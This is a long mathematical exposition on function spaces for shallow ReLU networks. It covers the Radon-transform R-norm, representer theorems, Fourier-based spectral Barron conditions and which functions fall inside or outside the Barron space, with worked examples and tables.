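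In a CT scan, each X-ray measures the total density along one line through the body, so the scanner records the Radon transform of a slice and the software inverts it. If f equals 1 on the unit disk and 0 elsewhere, then Rf(w, t) is the length of the chord at distance |t| from the centre, which is 2√(1 − t²) for every direction w.

The transform is useful here because each hyperplane becomes a single point (w, t), and so does each crease. One can then recover the network from the function:

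1. Write f as an integral of neurons σ(w·x − t) with density α(w, t), plus an affine function. The pairs (w, t) and (−w, −t) describe the same hyperplane, so give them equal density.
2. Take the Laplacian. Each neuron turns into a mass on its hyperplane, so Δf(x) adds up α over all the hyperplanes through x.
3. Undo this sum. Adding up over hyperplanes blurs α, and a classical inversion formula removes the blur by differentiating d − 1 more times and then taking the Radon transform.

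The result is α = −γ_d R[(−Δ)^((d+1)/2) f], with the constant γ_d = 1/(2(2π)^(d−1)). The total variation of α is what Ongie and colleagues call the R-norm:

‖f‖_R = γ_d ∫∫ |R[(−Δ)^((d+1)/2) f](w, t)| dt dw.

The power of the Laplacian applies d + 1 derivatives, two to reduce neurons to their creases and d − 1 to remove the blur. In odd dimensions these are ordinary derivatives, and one can also take the Radon transform first and then differentiate d + 1 times in t. In even dimensions the power is fractional and multiplies a wave sin(ξ·x) by |ξ|^(d+1), as ordinary derivatives do in odd dimensions, up to sign. When d = 1, a hyperplane is a point, Rf is f itself, and the formula reduces to ∫|f″|.

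As an example in three dimensions, let f(x) = (1 − |x|²)² on the unit ball and 0 outside. A plane at distance |t| < 1 from the centre cuts the ball in a disk, and the integral of f over that disk is π(1 − t²)³/3. The fourth derivative in t is 24π(1 − 5t²) for |t| < 1, plus point masses of 16π at t = −1 and t = 1, where the third derivative jumps. The integral of its absolute value, including the point masses, is about 291. Multiplying by 4π, the area of the sphere of directions, and by γ_3 = 1/(8π²) gives a norm of 46.3, the value Ongie and colleagues report. The same calculation also gives the network, whose neurons fold downward along planes within 0.447 of the centre, upward along planes further out that still cut the ball, and downward again along planes that just touch it.

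With one input, the same profile has R-norm 6.2. In five dimensions its R-norm is infinite, because taking six derivatives of Rf gives something more singular than a point mass at t = ±1. The number of derivatives also determines how the norm changes as a spike narrows. Shrinking a bump to a fraction ε of its width while keeping its height multiplies the R-norm by 1/ε in every dimension. With d − 1 derivatives instead of d + 1, narrower spikes would have smaller norms, and the lowest-norm way to fit any data would be to put a narrow spike on each point.

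The formula requires more smoothness than a finite network has, so Ongie and colleagues extend it by duality, moving the derivatives onto smooth test functions. If the neurons have |w_i| = 1 and no two creases coincide, the R-norm is the sum of |a_i|.

The R-norm is zero for affine functions, because the Laplacian removes them. It therefore equals the smallest weight-decay penalty only if the network also has a linear term v·x that carries no penalty. Without this term, the smallest penalty is at least the larger of ‖f‖_R and 2|g| and at most their sum, where g is the average gradient of f over a very large sphere. With one input, it is always the larger of the two. With more inputs, it can be the sum, as for |x_1| + x_2. The function |x_1| bends only in the x_1 direction, so redistributing weight among the neurons that produce the bend can only add multiples of x_1. Separate neurons must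 represent x_2, which brings the penalty to 2 + 2 = 4.

### Fitting data with finitely many neurons

So far f was known. In learning we only have n data points (x_i, y_i), and we look for the function that minimises

loss on the n points + λ‖f‖_R

among all functions with finite R-norm. This is a search over networks of infinite width. Parhi and Nowak (2020), in *Banach Space Representer Theorems for Neural Networks and Ridge Splines*, prove that it always has a solution of the form

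f(x) = a_1 σ(w_1·x + b_1) + … + a_m σ(w_m·x + b_m) + v·x + c, with m ≤ n − d − 1.

With 1,000 data points and 10 inputs, 989 neurons and a linear term are enough. The result requires a strictly convex loss that grows without bound, and data points that do not all lie on one hyperplane. The name "representer theorem" comes from kernel methods, where the best fit is a weighted sum of copies of the kernel, one centred on each data point, whereas here the data do not fix the neurons in advance.

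The reason is mostly linear algebra. The loss depends on f only through the n predictions f(x_1), …, f(x_n). Suppose an optimal network has more than n neurons. Each neuron contributes a list of n values, one per data point, and more than n such lists are linearly dependent, so we can change the outer weights in certain proportions without changing any prediction. The penalty changes at a constant rate until some outer weight changes sign. That rate must be zero, because otherwise changing the weights in one direction or its opposite would improve on the optimum. We can therefore continue until an outer weight reaches zero, then remove that neuron. Repeating this leaves at most n neurons. The penalty does not apply to the affine part, which has d + 1 coefficients, and this lowers the number to n − d − 1.

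For infinite networks, the same argument applies to the set of all optimal measures, which is convex, with groups of neurons in place of single ones. Each extreme point of this set consists of at most n − d − 1 point masses. It is harder to prove that an optimum exists. On the whole space, creases can move off to infinity, so the compactness argument that worked on the sphere doesn't apply. Parhi and Nowak prove existence despite this, and they also show that no optimal crease is further from the origin than the furthest data point.

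A network with n − d − 1 neurons and a free linear term, trained to a global minimum with weight decay, therefore also solves the infinite-width problem. Adding more neurons can't lower the minimum. Training may not reach this minimum, however, because the loss is not convex in the weights.

### When several functions fit equally well

A solution with few neurons exists by the theorem, but there may be others. For example, all three functions below pass through the points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3), and the slope of each rises from 0 to 2.

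| Function | Neurons | Penalty, biases free | Penalty, biases included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2σ(x − 1.5) | 1 | 2 | 3.606 |
| σ(x − 1) + σ(x − 2) | 2 | 2 | 3.650 |
| Slope rising steadily between x = 1 and x = 2 | infinitely many | 2 | 3.620 |

The slope of any interpolant has total variation at least 2, so all three functions are optimal when the biases and the linear term are unpenalized, and so is any weighted average of them. The second function joins the points with straight lines. Savarese and colleagues show that straight-line interpolation is always a solution, given suitable slopes beyond the outermost points. It is the only solution unless the line bends the same way at two neighbouring data points, as it does here at x = 1 and x = 2. The change of slope can then happen anywhere between those two points.

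Trained networks also reach different solutions. Savarese and colleagues fitted ten points with networks of 20 and 100 neurons, using very weak weight decay. Both networks reached the optimal penalty of 4.35, but they computed visibly different functions. *Sparsest Piecewise-Linear Regression of One-Dimensional Data* (Debarre, Denoyelle and colleagues, 2020) gives a formula for the smallest number of creases a solution can have, and a fast algorithm that finds a solution with that number.

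Penalising the biases as well multiplies each change of slope at t by √(1 + t²). Because this factor curves upward as a function of t, combining two creases into one between them lowers the penalty, and the single neuron has the lowest penalty of the three. The l1 version of the Barron norm uses 1 + |t| instead, which gives 5 for all three functions, so they remain tied. *Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification* (2026) describes Boursier and Flammarion's general 2023 result that penalising the biases favours interpolants with few neurons and makes the solution unique in almost all cases. It also cites Nakhleh and Nowak's 2025 proof that certain penalties that grow more slowly than |a||w| always select a network with the fewest possible neurons.

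Having several outputs can also break the ties, but it selects a different function. *The Effects of Multi-Task Learning on ReLU Neural Network Functions* (2024) shows that when a network with one input fits several sets of labels with shared neurons, the solution is almost always unique and joins the points with straight lines, even where fewer neurons could fit the data.

### How the R-norm differs from the Barron norm

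The R-norm is a seminorm, so it can be zero for functions that aren't zero. On [0, 1], the function 100x has R-norm 0 and Barron norm 100. The R-norm also doesn't depend on how far a crease is from the origin. On the whole line, σ(x − 1000) has R-norm 1 but Barron norm 1,001. A function with creases at 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, where the slope rises by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, has R-norm 1 and an infinite Barron norm. *Elliptic Regularity Theory in Barron Spaces* (2026) attributes the variety of Barron-type spaces in the literature to whether the norm controls the biases or only the weights.

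On a bounded domain the difference nearly disappears, since creases outside the domain contribute only affine functions inside it. Siegel and Xu prove that the smallest R-norm among all extensions of f to the whole space equals the smallest variation norm obtainable by adding an affine function to f. Adding the L2 norm of f to this minimum R-norm gives a full norm that is equivalent to the variation norm, and hence to the Barron norm. The space is therefore the same, but the constants in this last equivalence depend on d, so a bound in one norm can become much weaker when restated in the other.

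### Weighted variation spaces

*Weighted variation spaces and approximation by shallow ReLU networks* (DeVore, Nowak and colleagues, 2023) points out a drawback of defining the norm on a bounded domain through extensions. Every neuron with |w| = 1 whose crease meets the domain has the same norm, however little of the domain it affects. On the unit disk, σ(w·x − 0.99) is zero except on a thin sliver at the edge, where it never exceeds 0.01, yet it has the same norm as a neuron whose crease passes through the center.

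They therefore multiply the contribution of σ(w·x − t) to the norm on the disk by 1 − t, so the neuron on the sliver contributes 0.01. The resulting weighted variation space is strictly larger than the ordinary one, yet finite networks approximate its functions at the same rate. For example, √(1 − x_1) becomes infinitely steep at the edge point (1, 0), so it isn't a Barron function on the disk. Its second derivative in x_1 has size (1 − x_1)^(-3/2)/4, whose integral up to 1 is infinite. Multiplying by 1 − x_1 makes the integral finite, so the function belongs to the weighted space.

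The right weight depends on how much of the crease lies inside the domain, and therefore on the domain's shape. On a disk, creases near the edge are short. On a square, a crease parallel to a side keeps its full length up to the edge, and only creases that cut off a corner become short. *Boundary Geometry Determines Optimal Shallow ReLU Approximation under Weighted Coefficient Constraints* (2026) finds that the geometry of the boundary determines how small the weights can be before the approximation rate worsens.

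*Minimum-Norm Interpolation in Weighted Variation Spaces* (2026) studies data fitting in these larger spaces, on the unit ball and for all powers of ReLU. If the target function is in the space and the data points are dense enough, the paper bounds the error of every minimum-norm interpolant, even when there are several.

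## The Fourier condition and the different spaces called Barron

The Radon formula gives a function's norm exactly, but it takes d + 1 derivatives, which is rarely practical by hand when d is large. Barron's original Fourier condition only bounds the norm from above, and the bound is infinite for some functions with a small norm. However, it needs just one integral, which is easy to calculate for many functions.

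### Barron's condition

The Fourier transform writes a function as a mixture of waves. For a real function f,

f(x) = ∫ |f̂(ω)| cos(ω·x + θ(ω)) dω,

where |f̂(ω)| is the amplitude of the wave with frequency vector ω and θ(ω) is its phase. The wave varies in the direction of ω, and it oscillates faster the longer ω is. Barron required the integral

C_f = ∫ |ω| |f̂(ω)| dω

to be finite. A wave with amplitude |f̂(ω)| has slopes of up to |ω||f̂(ω)|, so C_f adds up the steepness of all the waves. On a ball of radius r, m sigmoidal neurons can then bring the squared L2 error down to (2rC_f)²/m, with outer weights whose absolute values add up to at most 2rC_f.

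The data lie in a bounded region, so we can continue f outside it however we like, and every continuation gives a valid bound. The function x_1, for example, has no finite C_f on the whole space, but it has one if we bend it smoothly to zero outside the region. Barron left open how to find the best continuation.

Later authors replaced |ω| by other powers. The spectral Barron space of order s contains the functions that have a continuation with

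∫ (1 + |ω|)^s |f̂(ω)| dω < ∞,

and its norm is the smallest value of this integral. Liao and Ming (2025), in *Spectral Barron Space for Deep Neural Network Approximation*, trace such spaces back to Lars Hörmander's work of 1963, thirty years before Barron's paper. They also show that the 1 matters. On the whole space, the integral of |ω|^s |f̂(ω)| alone hardly registers waves of very low frequency, however large their amplitudes, and with it as the norm the space is not complete.

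### Writing a wave with ReLU neurons

For ReLU, the condition that works has order 2. We can see why by building a single wave out of neurons. We write ‖ω‖_1 for the sum of the absolute values of the entries of ω.

1. Expand a wave in one variable z around 0, using Taylor's formula with the remainder as an integral: cos(z + θ) = cos θ − z sin θ − ∫ cos(u + θ)(z − u) du, with u running from 0 to z.
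2. For positive z, the factor z − u equals σ(z − u), which is zero once u passes z. We can therefore let u run up to any fixed p ≥ z without changing the integral. For negative z, the neurons σ(u − z) do the same job, with u running from some fixed −q ≤ z up to 0. The wave is now a constant, a linear term and an integral of ReLU neurons.
3. Substitute z = ω·x. On the unit cube, ω·x is at most the sum p of the positive entries of ω and at least −q, where q is the sum of the absolute values of the negative ones. So the creases fill an interval of length p + q = ‖ω‖_1.
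4. Add up the sizes of the neurons. The one with its crease at u has inner weights ω and bias −u, or the reverse, so its size is at most ‖ω‖_1 + |u|. Integrating over u gives ‖ω‖_1² + (p² + q²)/2, which is at most 1.5‖ω‖_1².
5. Multiply by |f̂(ω)| and integrate over all the waves. The constants add up to f(0) and the linear terms to ∇f(0)·x, which contribute at most |f(0)| and ‖∇f(0)‖_1 to the norm.

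Let γ(f) be the smallest value of ∫ ‖ω‖_1² |f̂(ω)| dω over all continuations of f. The steps above show that ‖f‖_B is at most 1.5γ(f) + ‖∇f(0)‖_1 + |f(0)|. Klusowski and Barron (2016), in *Approximation by Combinations of ReLU and Squared ReLU Ridge Functions*, used spectral conditions to describe functions that such networks approximate well. The bound usually quoted, which E and colleagues state, is slightly looser:

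‖f‖_B ≤ 2γ(f) + 2‖∇f(0)‖_1 + 2|f(0)|.

One factor of ‖ω‖_1 comes from the steepness of the neurons and the other from the length of the interval that their creases have to fill. No construction can avoid the square, as cos(kx) on [0, 1] shows. Its slope swings between −k and k about k/π times, and each swing changes it by 2k. The changes add up to about 2k²/π, and the Barron norm is at least as large as this sum. For ten full periods, k = 20π and the sum is about 2,513.

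### A Gaussian, and a function with a huge constant

For the Gaussian exp(−|x|²/(2ℓ²)) with width ℓ, the amplitudes |f̂(ω)| form a Gaussian probability density in which each coordinate of ω has standard deviation 1/ℓ. The Fourier integrals are therefore expected values. The expected value of |ω|² is d/ℓ², C_f is slightly less than √d/ℓ, and the expected value of ‖ω‖_1² is (d + 2d(d − 1)/π)/ℓ².

| Inputs d | Width ℓ | C_f | Second order, with the Euclidean length | Second order, with the l1 norm |
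|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 3.08 | 10 | 67 |
| 100 | 1 | 9.98 | 100 | 6,403 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 99.8 | 10,000 | 640,254 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.00 | 1 | 64 |

The last column bounds γ(f). Since the gradient at the origin is zero and f(0) = 1, the Barron norm for d = 100 and ℓ = 1 is at most 2 × 6,403 + 2 = 12,808. This bound is large, but it grows like d², not exponentially. Halving the width doubles C_f and quadruples the second-order integrals.

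A Gaussian of width 1 is very narrow in 100 dimensions. At a typical point of the unit cube, |x|² is about 33 and the Gaussian has dropped to about 6 × 10^(-8). To stay near 1 over most of the cube, it needs a width of around √d, as in the last row. At that width its constants are small.

Some smooth functions have a very large C_f. Barron warned that C_f is a d-dimensional integral and is often exponentially large in d, in which case the rate 1/m is little help. For example, the amplitudes of g(t) = sin t + (1/3) sin 3t add up to 4/3, but the two waves partly cancel, so |g| stays below 0.95. The product g(x_1)g(x_2)…g(x_100) therefore never exceeds 0.003, yet its amplitudes add up to (4/3)^100, or about 3 × 10^12. Every wave in the product has |ω| ≥ 10, so on the whole space C_f is more than 3 × 10^13.

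### Three spaces with one name

Caragea, Petersen and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Neural network approximation and estimation of classifiers with classification boundary*, found that the literature uses the name Barron for at least three kinds of space. Besides the Fourier spaces and the ReLU space, one consists of infinitely wide networks with the Heaviside activation H(z), which is 0 for negative z and 1 otherwise. Since H(λz) = H(z) for λ > 0, the length of the inner weights has no effect, and the norm of this space minimizes the average of |a| alone.

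On a bounded domain, the spaces are related as follows:

- The ReLU space lies inside the Heaviside space. A ramp is a stack of thin steps: σ(z) = ∫ H(z − t) dt, with t running from 0 to any c ≥ z.
- The Fourier space of order 1 lies inside the Heaviside space. If we stop Taylor's formula one term earlier, the remainder is an integral of steps instead of ramps. The steps have no steepness to pay for, so only one factor of ‖ω‖_1 is left.
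- The Fourier space of order 2 lies inside the ReLU space, by the derivation above.

This explains why Barron needed only the first power of |ω|. He worked with sigmoids, which can approximate step functions as closely as we like without increasing the outer weights.

Caragea and colleagues prove that the Fourier space of order 1 does not lie inside the ReLU space, and more generally that the Fourier space of order s lies inside it only if s ≥ 2. Their proof uses the fact that the slope of a Barron function f along any line parallel to an axis has total variation at most 4‖f‖_B. If every function in the Fourier space of order s were a Barron function, then by the closed graph theorem there would be a single constant K such that the total variation of the slope is at most K times the Fourier norm for every function in the space. But for the wave cos(kx_1), smoothly cut off outside the domain,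 the variation of the slope grows like k² and the Fourier norm only like k^s, so s must be at least 2.

The sine series of Lu and Zhang has a finite C_f but an infinite Barron norm. Its i-th wave, sin(13^i πx)/(26^i π), contributes 1/2^i to C_f, so C_f = 1. The slope of the series is a Weierstrass function, which is nowhere differentiable. A function with finite total variation is differentiable almost everywhere, so the slope has infinite total variation and the Barron norm is infinite.

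Caragea and colleagues also correct an earlier claim that the Fourier space of order 1 embeds in the ReLU space. The earlier work cited Barron for this, but Barron had only shown the embedding in the Heaviside space. Barron's error bound does carry over to ReLU networks, which makes the mistake easy to make. E and Wojtowytsch point out that σ(z + 1) − σ(z) is sigmoidal, so a pair of ReLU neurons can replace each sigmoid. ReLU networks therefore approximate the sine series at Barron's rate, but their path norms grow without limit as the error shrinks.

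### What the Fourier condition misses

The ReLU space also contains functions that the Fourier spaces of order 1 and 2 leave out. The hat function max(1 − |x|, 0), which three neurons represent exactly, has the Fourier transform

f̂(ω) = (1 − cos ω)/(πω²).

The hat's Fourier transform decays slowly, like 1/ω², because sharp corners require waves of very high frequency. Multiplying it by ω² leaves (1 − cos ω)/π, which doesn't decay, so the second-order integral is infinite. The first-order integral is also infinite, but it grows much more slowly. Over frequencies up to a million, it comes to about 9.2, while the second-order integral comes to about 637,000. The hat's Barron norm on the whole line is still finite, and equals 6.

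No extension of the function beyond [−1, 1] makes C_f finite, because the slope jumps at 0, inside the interval. If C_f were finite, the slope would be a sum of waves whose amplitudes have a finite total, and such a sum is continuous. For the same reason, C_f is infinite for every finite ReLU network that isn't affine on the domain. E and Wojtowytsch conclude that the Fourier integral can greatly overestimate the number and size of the weights a function needs.

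The following table shows where four functions belong on the cube [−1, 1]^d, each as a function of x_1 alone.

| Function | Fourier, order 1 | Fourier, order 2 | ReLU | Heaviside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Sine series with a Weierstrass slope | yes | no | no | yes |
| Hat | no | no | yes | yes |
| Step H(x_1) | no | no | no | yes |

So Barron's own class and the ReLU space overlap, but neither contains the other. The claim that "the spectral Barron space is smaller than the Barron space" is true for order 2 and false for order 1, as Liao and Ming also note.

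The Fourier norm also doesn't depend on the phases of the waves, which affect a function's shape. Liao and Ming use a family of complex-valued functions that all have the same amplitudes as one Gaussian but different phases. The functions have identical Fourier norms, but they become flatter and more spread out along the family.

### How many derivatives are enough

Ordinary smoothness also guarantees a finite Fourier integral, if there is enough of it. In Fourier terms, a function is in the Sobolev space H^s if (1 + |ω|)^s |f̂(ω)| is square-integrable. To pass from this to the integral of order 2, write

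(1 + |ω|)² |f̂(ω)| = (1 + |ω|)^(2−s) · (1 + |ω|)^s |f̂(ω)|

and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The second factor gives the Sobolev norm. The first gives the square root of ∫ (1 + |ω|)^(4−2s) dω, which is finite only if 2s − 4 > d, because in d dimensions the volume of frequencies near length R grows like R^(d−1). Every function in H^s with s > d/2 + 2 is therefore a Barron function on a bounded domain. E and Wojtowytsch add that for functions defined only on a domain with a smooth enough boundary, a standard extension theorem gives the same result for whole numbers s.

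The number of derivatives required grows with the dimension, from more than three with two inputs to more than 52 with 100. According to *Integral Representations of Sobolev Spaces via ReLU^k Activation Function* (2025), the largest Sobolev space inside the ReLU Barron space has s = (d + 3)/2, which is 51.5 for d = 100, so going through the Fourier transform requires only half a derivative more than necessary. The functions in this Sobolev space are exactly the integrals of neurons over the sphere with a square-integrable density a(w, b), whereas Barron functions allow any signed measure, including point masses.

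Some functions of 100 variables with 51 square-integrable derivatives are therefore not Barron functions. A single neuron is a Barron function even though it has fewer than 1.5 derivatives in the Sobolev sense.

The embedding also shows little about what networks gain over older methods, because for s > d/2 + 2 the classical rate N^(-s/d) is already better than N^(-1/2). Barron made the same comparison and found that the rates match at s = d/2. He added that series methods still need exponentially many terms before the rate becomes meaningful, which makes them impractical when d is large.

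The d/2 in the smoothness requirement remains even with a weaker frequency weight. *Sobolev Approximation of Deep ReLU Networks in Log-Barron Space* (2026) replaces the power of |ω| with a logarithm, which gives a space larger than all the spectral Barron spaces of positive order. For s < d/2, H^s still contains functions outside this larger space. The d/2 arises because membership requires a finite sum of amplitudes, while a Sobolev norm controls only the sum of their squares.

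Besov spaces locate the spectral spaces more precisely. Split f into pieces f_0, f_1, f_2, …, where f_j contains the frequencies of length roughly 2^j. Liao and Ming prove two embeddings on the whole space:

- If the sum of 2^(j(s + d/2)) times the L2 norm of f_j is finite, then f is in the spectral Barron space of order s.
- If f is in that space, then the sum of 2^(js) times the largest value of |f_j| is finite.

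The first condition defines the Besov space B^(s+d/2)_(2,1) and the second B^s_(∞,1). The second embedding holds because a sum of waves never exceeds the sum of their amplitudes. Both embeddings are sharp, meaning that no larger Besov space fits inside the spectral space and no smaller one contains it. The gap of d/2 derivatives between them therefore cannot be closed, and no Besov space equals the spectral space.

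Liao and Ming also track the constants. For s = 2, the constant in the first embedding is 16 for d = 1, about 409 for d = 10 and about 0.00014 for d = 100. They take this as a sign that the embedding is effective in high dimension. But a tiny constant does not by itself make the bound small, because the Besov norm multiplies the j-th piece by 2^(j(2 + d/2)), which is 2^(52j) for d = 100.

### Higher powers and other activations

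The conditions for steps and ramps are the first two cases of a pattern. Heeringa and colleagues prove that the spectral Barron space of order k + 1 lies inside the Barron space for ReLU^k, for every positive integer k. They expand the wave up to the term in z^k, and the remainder is an integral of ReLU^k neurons with a factor of ‖ω‖_1^(k+1). The Heaviside function is the case k = 0. For a smoother activation, the Fourier transform must decay faster, because smoother neurons are worse at representing rapid oscillation.

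They also give a general rule for comparing two Lipschitz activations φ and ψ (functions of bounded slope). Suppose φ is itself an infinite network of ψ neurons in one variable,

φ(z) = ∫ ψ(wz + b) dγ(w, b),

and the integral of 1 + |w| + |b| against |γ| has a finite value K. Replacing each φ neuron by ψ neurons then shows that every Barron function for φ is a Barron function for ψ, with a norm at most K times as large. In particular, smoothing an activation can only shrink its space, since averaging shifted copies of ψ amounts to averaging neurons with shifted biases. Heeringa and colleagues use this to show that the tanh space lies inside the arctan space.

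The inclusion of the tanh space in the ReLU space is strict. The ReLU space contains the hat, but the tanh space does not, because an integral of tanh neurons with finite norm has a continuous slope. The Fourier spaces of order 1 and above also exclude the hat. For ReLU^k with k above 1, Heeringa and colleagues prove the corresponding inclusion only when the inner weights and biases stay within a bounded set. The tanh norm grows in proportion to |w| + |b|, but the ReLU^k norm grows like (|w| + |b|)^k. Without the restriction, a finite tanh norm therefore does not bound the norm of the ReLU^k network that replaces the tanh network.

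## Which functions belong to the space and which do not

As the hat function showed, a function can have an infinite Fourier integral and still belong to the Barron space. To prove that a function lies outside the space, we need a property that every Barron function has and this function lacks. A single neuron has several simple properties, and some of them still hold when we average over infinitely many neurons.

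### Slope and growth

Write f as an integral of neurons with |w| + |b| = 1 against a measure μ whose total variation is ‖f‖_B. ReLU never changes by more than its input does, so

|σ(w·x + b) − σ(w·y + b)| ≤ |w·(x − y)| ≤ |x − y|.

Integrating this inequality against |μ| gives |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ ‖f‖_B |x − y|, so every Barron function is Lipschitz with constant at most ‖f‖_B. The function √(1 − x_1) is therefore not a Barron function on the unit disk, because its slope grows without bound as x_1 approaches 1.

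The converse is false, as the zigzag with infinitely many turns on [0, 1] showed. A Barron function also has a one-sided slope at every point in every direction, because each neuron has one and the Lipschitz bound lets us take the limit inside the integral. The zigzag has no one-sided slope at 0, because its average slope between 0 and x oscillates between −1/3 and 1/3 as x shrinks.

Rezaei and Wojtowytsch, in *The Barron-Lipschitz Energy Gap and Depth Separation Phenomena in Scientific Machine Learning*, build a minimisation problem in which this kind of difference matters. They look for a function u on [0, 1] that minimises

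∫ u²/x³ dx + the largest value of | |u′| − 1 |.

Zigzags with slopes 1 and −1 make this quantity arbitrarily small if their teeth shrink quickly enough towards 0. For Barron functions, it is at least 1. The slope of a Barron function on [0, 1] has finite total variation, so it approaches a limit at 0. The integral is infinite unless that limit is 0, in which case the second term is at least 1.

On the whole of R^d, the growth of Barron functions is also restricted. Dropping all the biases from the representation of f gives f_∞(x) = ∫ σ(w·x) dμ. This function is homogeneous, so along any ray from the origin it is either zero or proportional to the distance. Dropping the bias changes a neuron by at most |b| ≤ 1, so |f − f_∞| ≤ ‖f‖_B everywhere. Every Barron function is therefore the sum of a bounded function and a homogeneous one. E and Wojtowytsch prove this with a longer argument and the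 weaker bound 2‖f‖_B. The decomposition excludes √(1 + |x|), whose slope is at most 1/2, because it is unbounded but grows more slowly than |x|.

Bounded functions can also lie outside the space. For example, the sine is a Barron function on every bounded interval but not on the whole line. Its slope changes by the same total amount in each period, and a change in slope at t contributes its size times 1 + |t| to the norm, so the sum over all periods is infinite.

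### The norms of two radial functions

The Euclidean length |x| has a kink at the origin and grows linearly, so it passes these tests. To write it as a network, let ν be a random unit vector, uniformly distributed over all directions. The average of σ(ν·x) over ν doesn't change when we rotate x, and it doubles when x doubles, so it must be a multiple of |x|:

|x| = c_d E[σ(ν·x)], with c_d = 1/E[σ(ν_1)].

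For the constant, take a vector g of d independent standard normal variables. Its direction is uniform and independent of its length, so E[σ(g_1)] = E|g| · E[σ(ν_1)]. The left side is 1/√(2π), and therefore

c_d = √(2π) E|g| ≈ √(2πd),

because |g|² has mean d and |g| varies little around √d. The exact values are 2, π and 4 for d = 1, 2 and 3, and about 25 for d = 100.

No other representation has a smaller path norm. In the plane, the Laplacian of |x| is 1/|x|, and its integral over the unit disk is 2π. A neuron with |w| = 1 and outer weight 1 contributes the length of its crease inside the disk to this integral, which is at most 2. The neurons representing |x| therefore need a total weight of at least 2π/2 = π, which is c_2. The same comparison in d dimensions, with the area of a crease in place of its length, gives exactly c_d. So c_d is the norm of |x| on the unit ball when w is measured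 by its Euclidean length. If w is measured by its l1 norm instead, the path norm of the same representation is 2d.

Published papers give several other constants. E and Wojtowytsch give both 2√(πd) and an expression equivalent to √(2πd/e), which are about 35 and 15 for d = 100. Rezaei and Wojtowytsch give 2(d − 1), which is correct only for d = 3.

The function (|x|² + 1)^(-1/2) equals 1 at the origin and decays like 1/|x|. It is also an average over random directions, with a bump in place of the neuron:

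(|x|² + 1)^(-1/2) = E[h(g·x)], where h(z) = exp(−z²/2).

Since h and its slope vanish far to the left, h(z) = ∫ h″(t) σ(z − t) dt. Substituting z = g·x gives neurons with inner weights g and bias −t, whose sizes add up to

∫ |h″(t)| (|g| + |t|) dt ≈ 2.43|g| + 2.85.

Averaging over g shows that the norm is at most 2.43√d + 2.85, or about 27 for d = 100. E and Wojtowytsch state the bound as C√d.

### Where the kinks can lie

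A finite network has kinks only along whole hyperplanes. E and Wojtowytsch prove a similar result for all Barron functions, called the structure theorem. Every Barron function f is a sum f_0 + f_1 + f_2 + …, in which f_0 has a continuous gradient. Each of the other terms has a continuous gradient everywhere except on a single flat subspace (a point, a line, a plane and so on, up to dimension d − 1), and is constant in the directions parallel to that subspace. The kinks of f therefore lie in countably many flat subspaces.

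The proof starts from a formula for the kink. As we pass through a point x in the direction v, the slope of f jumps by

∫ |w·v| dμ(w, b), over the neurons whose crease passes through x.

So f can have a kink at x only if μ puts mass on those neurons. With two inputs, we can rescale every neuron so that (w_1, w_2, b) is a point on the ordinary unit sphere. The neurons whose crease passes through x satisfy w·x + b = 0, which is the equation of a great circle. It remains to find out which great circles have mass, and E and Wojtowytsch do this by splitting μ according to dimension:

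1. Take out every single point of the sphere that has mass. There are only countably many, because the total is finite: if the total variation is 10, at most 1,000 points can have a mass of 0.01 or more. Each of these points is one neuron, with a kink along a whole line.
2. Take out every great circle that still has mass. Two great circles meet in only two points, and single points no longer have any mass, so the masses of different circles add up. There are again only countably many. The neurons on one circle have creases that all pass through the same point of the plane (or are all parallel), and together they form a function with a kink at that point at most.
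3. The remaining measure gives no mass to any great circle. By the formula, its function has no kinks.

With more inputs, the same procedure continues through great spheres of dimension 2, 3 and so on up to d − 1.

A function in the space can have countably many kinks and still have one in every subinterval of [0, 1]. If q_1, q_2, q_3, … lists the rational numbers between 0 and 1, then the sum of σ(x − q_i)/2^i over all i has a norm of at most 2 and a kink at every q_i.

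In July 2026, Rezaei and Wojtowytsch sharpened the theorem for functions of two inputs. Suppose that the second derivatives of a Barron function are square-integrable outside some closed set K of locally finite length. Then K contains a union of straight lines that don't end inside the domain, and the second derivatives are square-integrable outside these lines. Only finitely many of the lines come near any given interior point. The square-integrability assumption rules out isolated kinks such as the tip of |x|. Around such a point the function looks like a cone at every magnification, and its second derivatives grow like 1/r at distance r. The integral of their square is then proportional to ∫ (1/r²) r dr, which is infinite.

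They apply this to a model of a thin elastic sheet in the shape of a ring, whose energy has terms for bending, stretching and folding. The lowest energies require a fold along a circle halfway between the two edges, but a Barron function can only fold the sheet along straight lines. For a ring with radii 14 and 15 and particular material constants, every Barron function has energy at least about 1.3 per cent above the minimum. The gap depends on the terms in the energy that involve second derivatives and folds. For a large class of energies that involve only u and its gradient, they also prove that Barron functions come as close to the minimum as Lipschitz functions do.

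### Functions that the structure theorem excludes

The following functions of three variables are all Lipschitz on bounded sets.

| Function | Where it has kinks | Barron function? |
|---|---|---|
| \|x\| | the origin | yes |
| √(x_1² + x_2²) | the x_3-axis | yes |
| max(x_1, x_2) | the plane x_1 = x_2 | yes |
| Distance to the unit sphere | the sphere and the origin | no |
| max(x_1, x_2, x_3) | three half-planes | no |
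| σ(x_1)σ(x_2) | two half-planes | no |

The distance to the unit sphere is not a Barron function because countably many planes can't cover the sphere. Each plane meets the sphere in at most a circle, and countably many circles have zero total area.

The maximum of three coordinates is not in the space, because its kinks cover only part of a plane. The function has a kink where x_1 and x_2 are equal and x_3 is smaller, which is half of the plane x_1 = x_2. Other planes and lower-dimensional subspaces cover no area of this half-plane, so the kink there must come from neurons whose crease is the plane x_1 = x_2. Such neurons change the slope by the same amount everywhere on the plane. But on the other half, where x_3 is the largest, the function equals x_3 and has no kink. The same argument excludes the maximum of any larger number of coordinates. The maximum of two coordinates is in the space,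 since it equals x_1 + σ(x_2 − x_1), and its kink covers the whole plane.

The product of two Barron functions need not be a Barron function, although it always is for functions of one variable on a bounded interval. For example, σ(x_1)σ(x_2) is not a Barron function, because its slope in the x_1 direction jumps by σ(x_2) at x_1 = 0, and the size of this jump varies along the plane. Multiplying a Barron function by a smooth function can also give a function outside the space, such as x_2σ(x_1), whose slope jumps by x_2 at x_1 = 0. *Some observations on high-dimensional partial differential equations with Barron data* (2020) explains that a second hidden layer is enough to form products, because multiplication is a Barron function of two variables on bounded sets.

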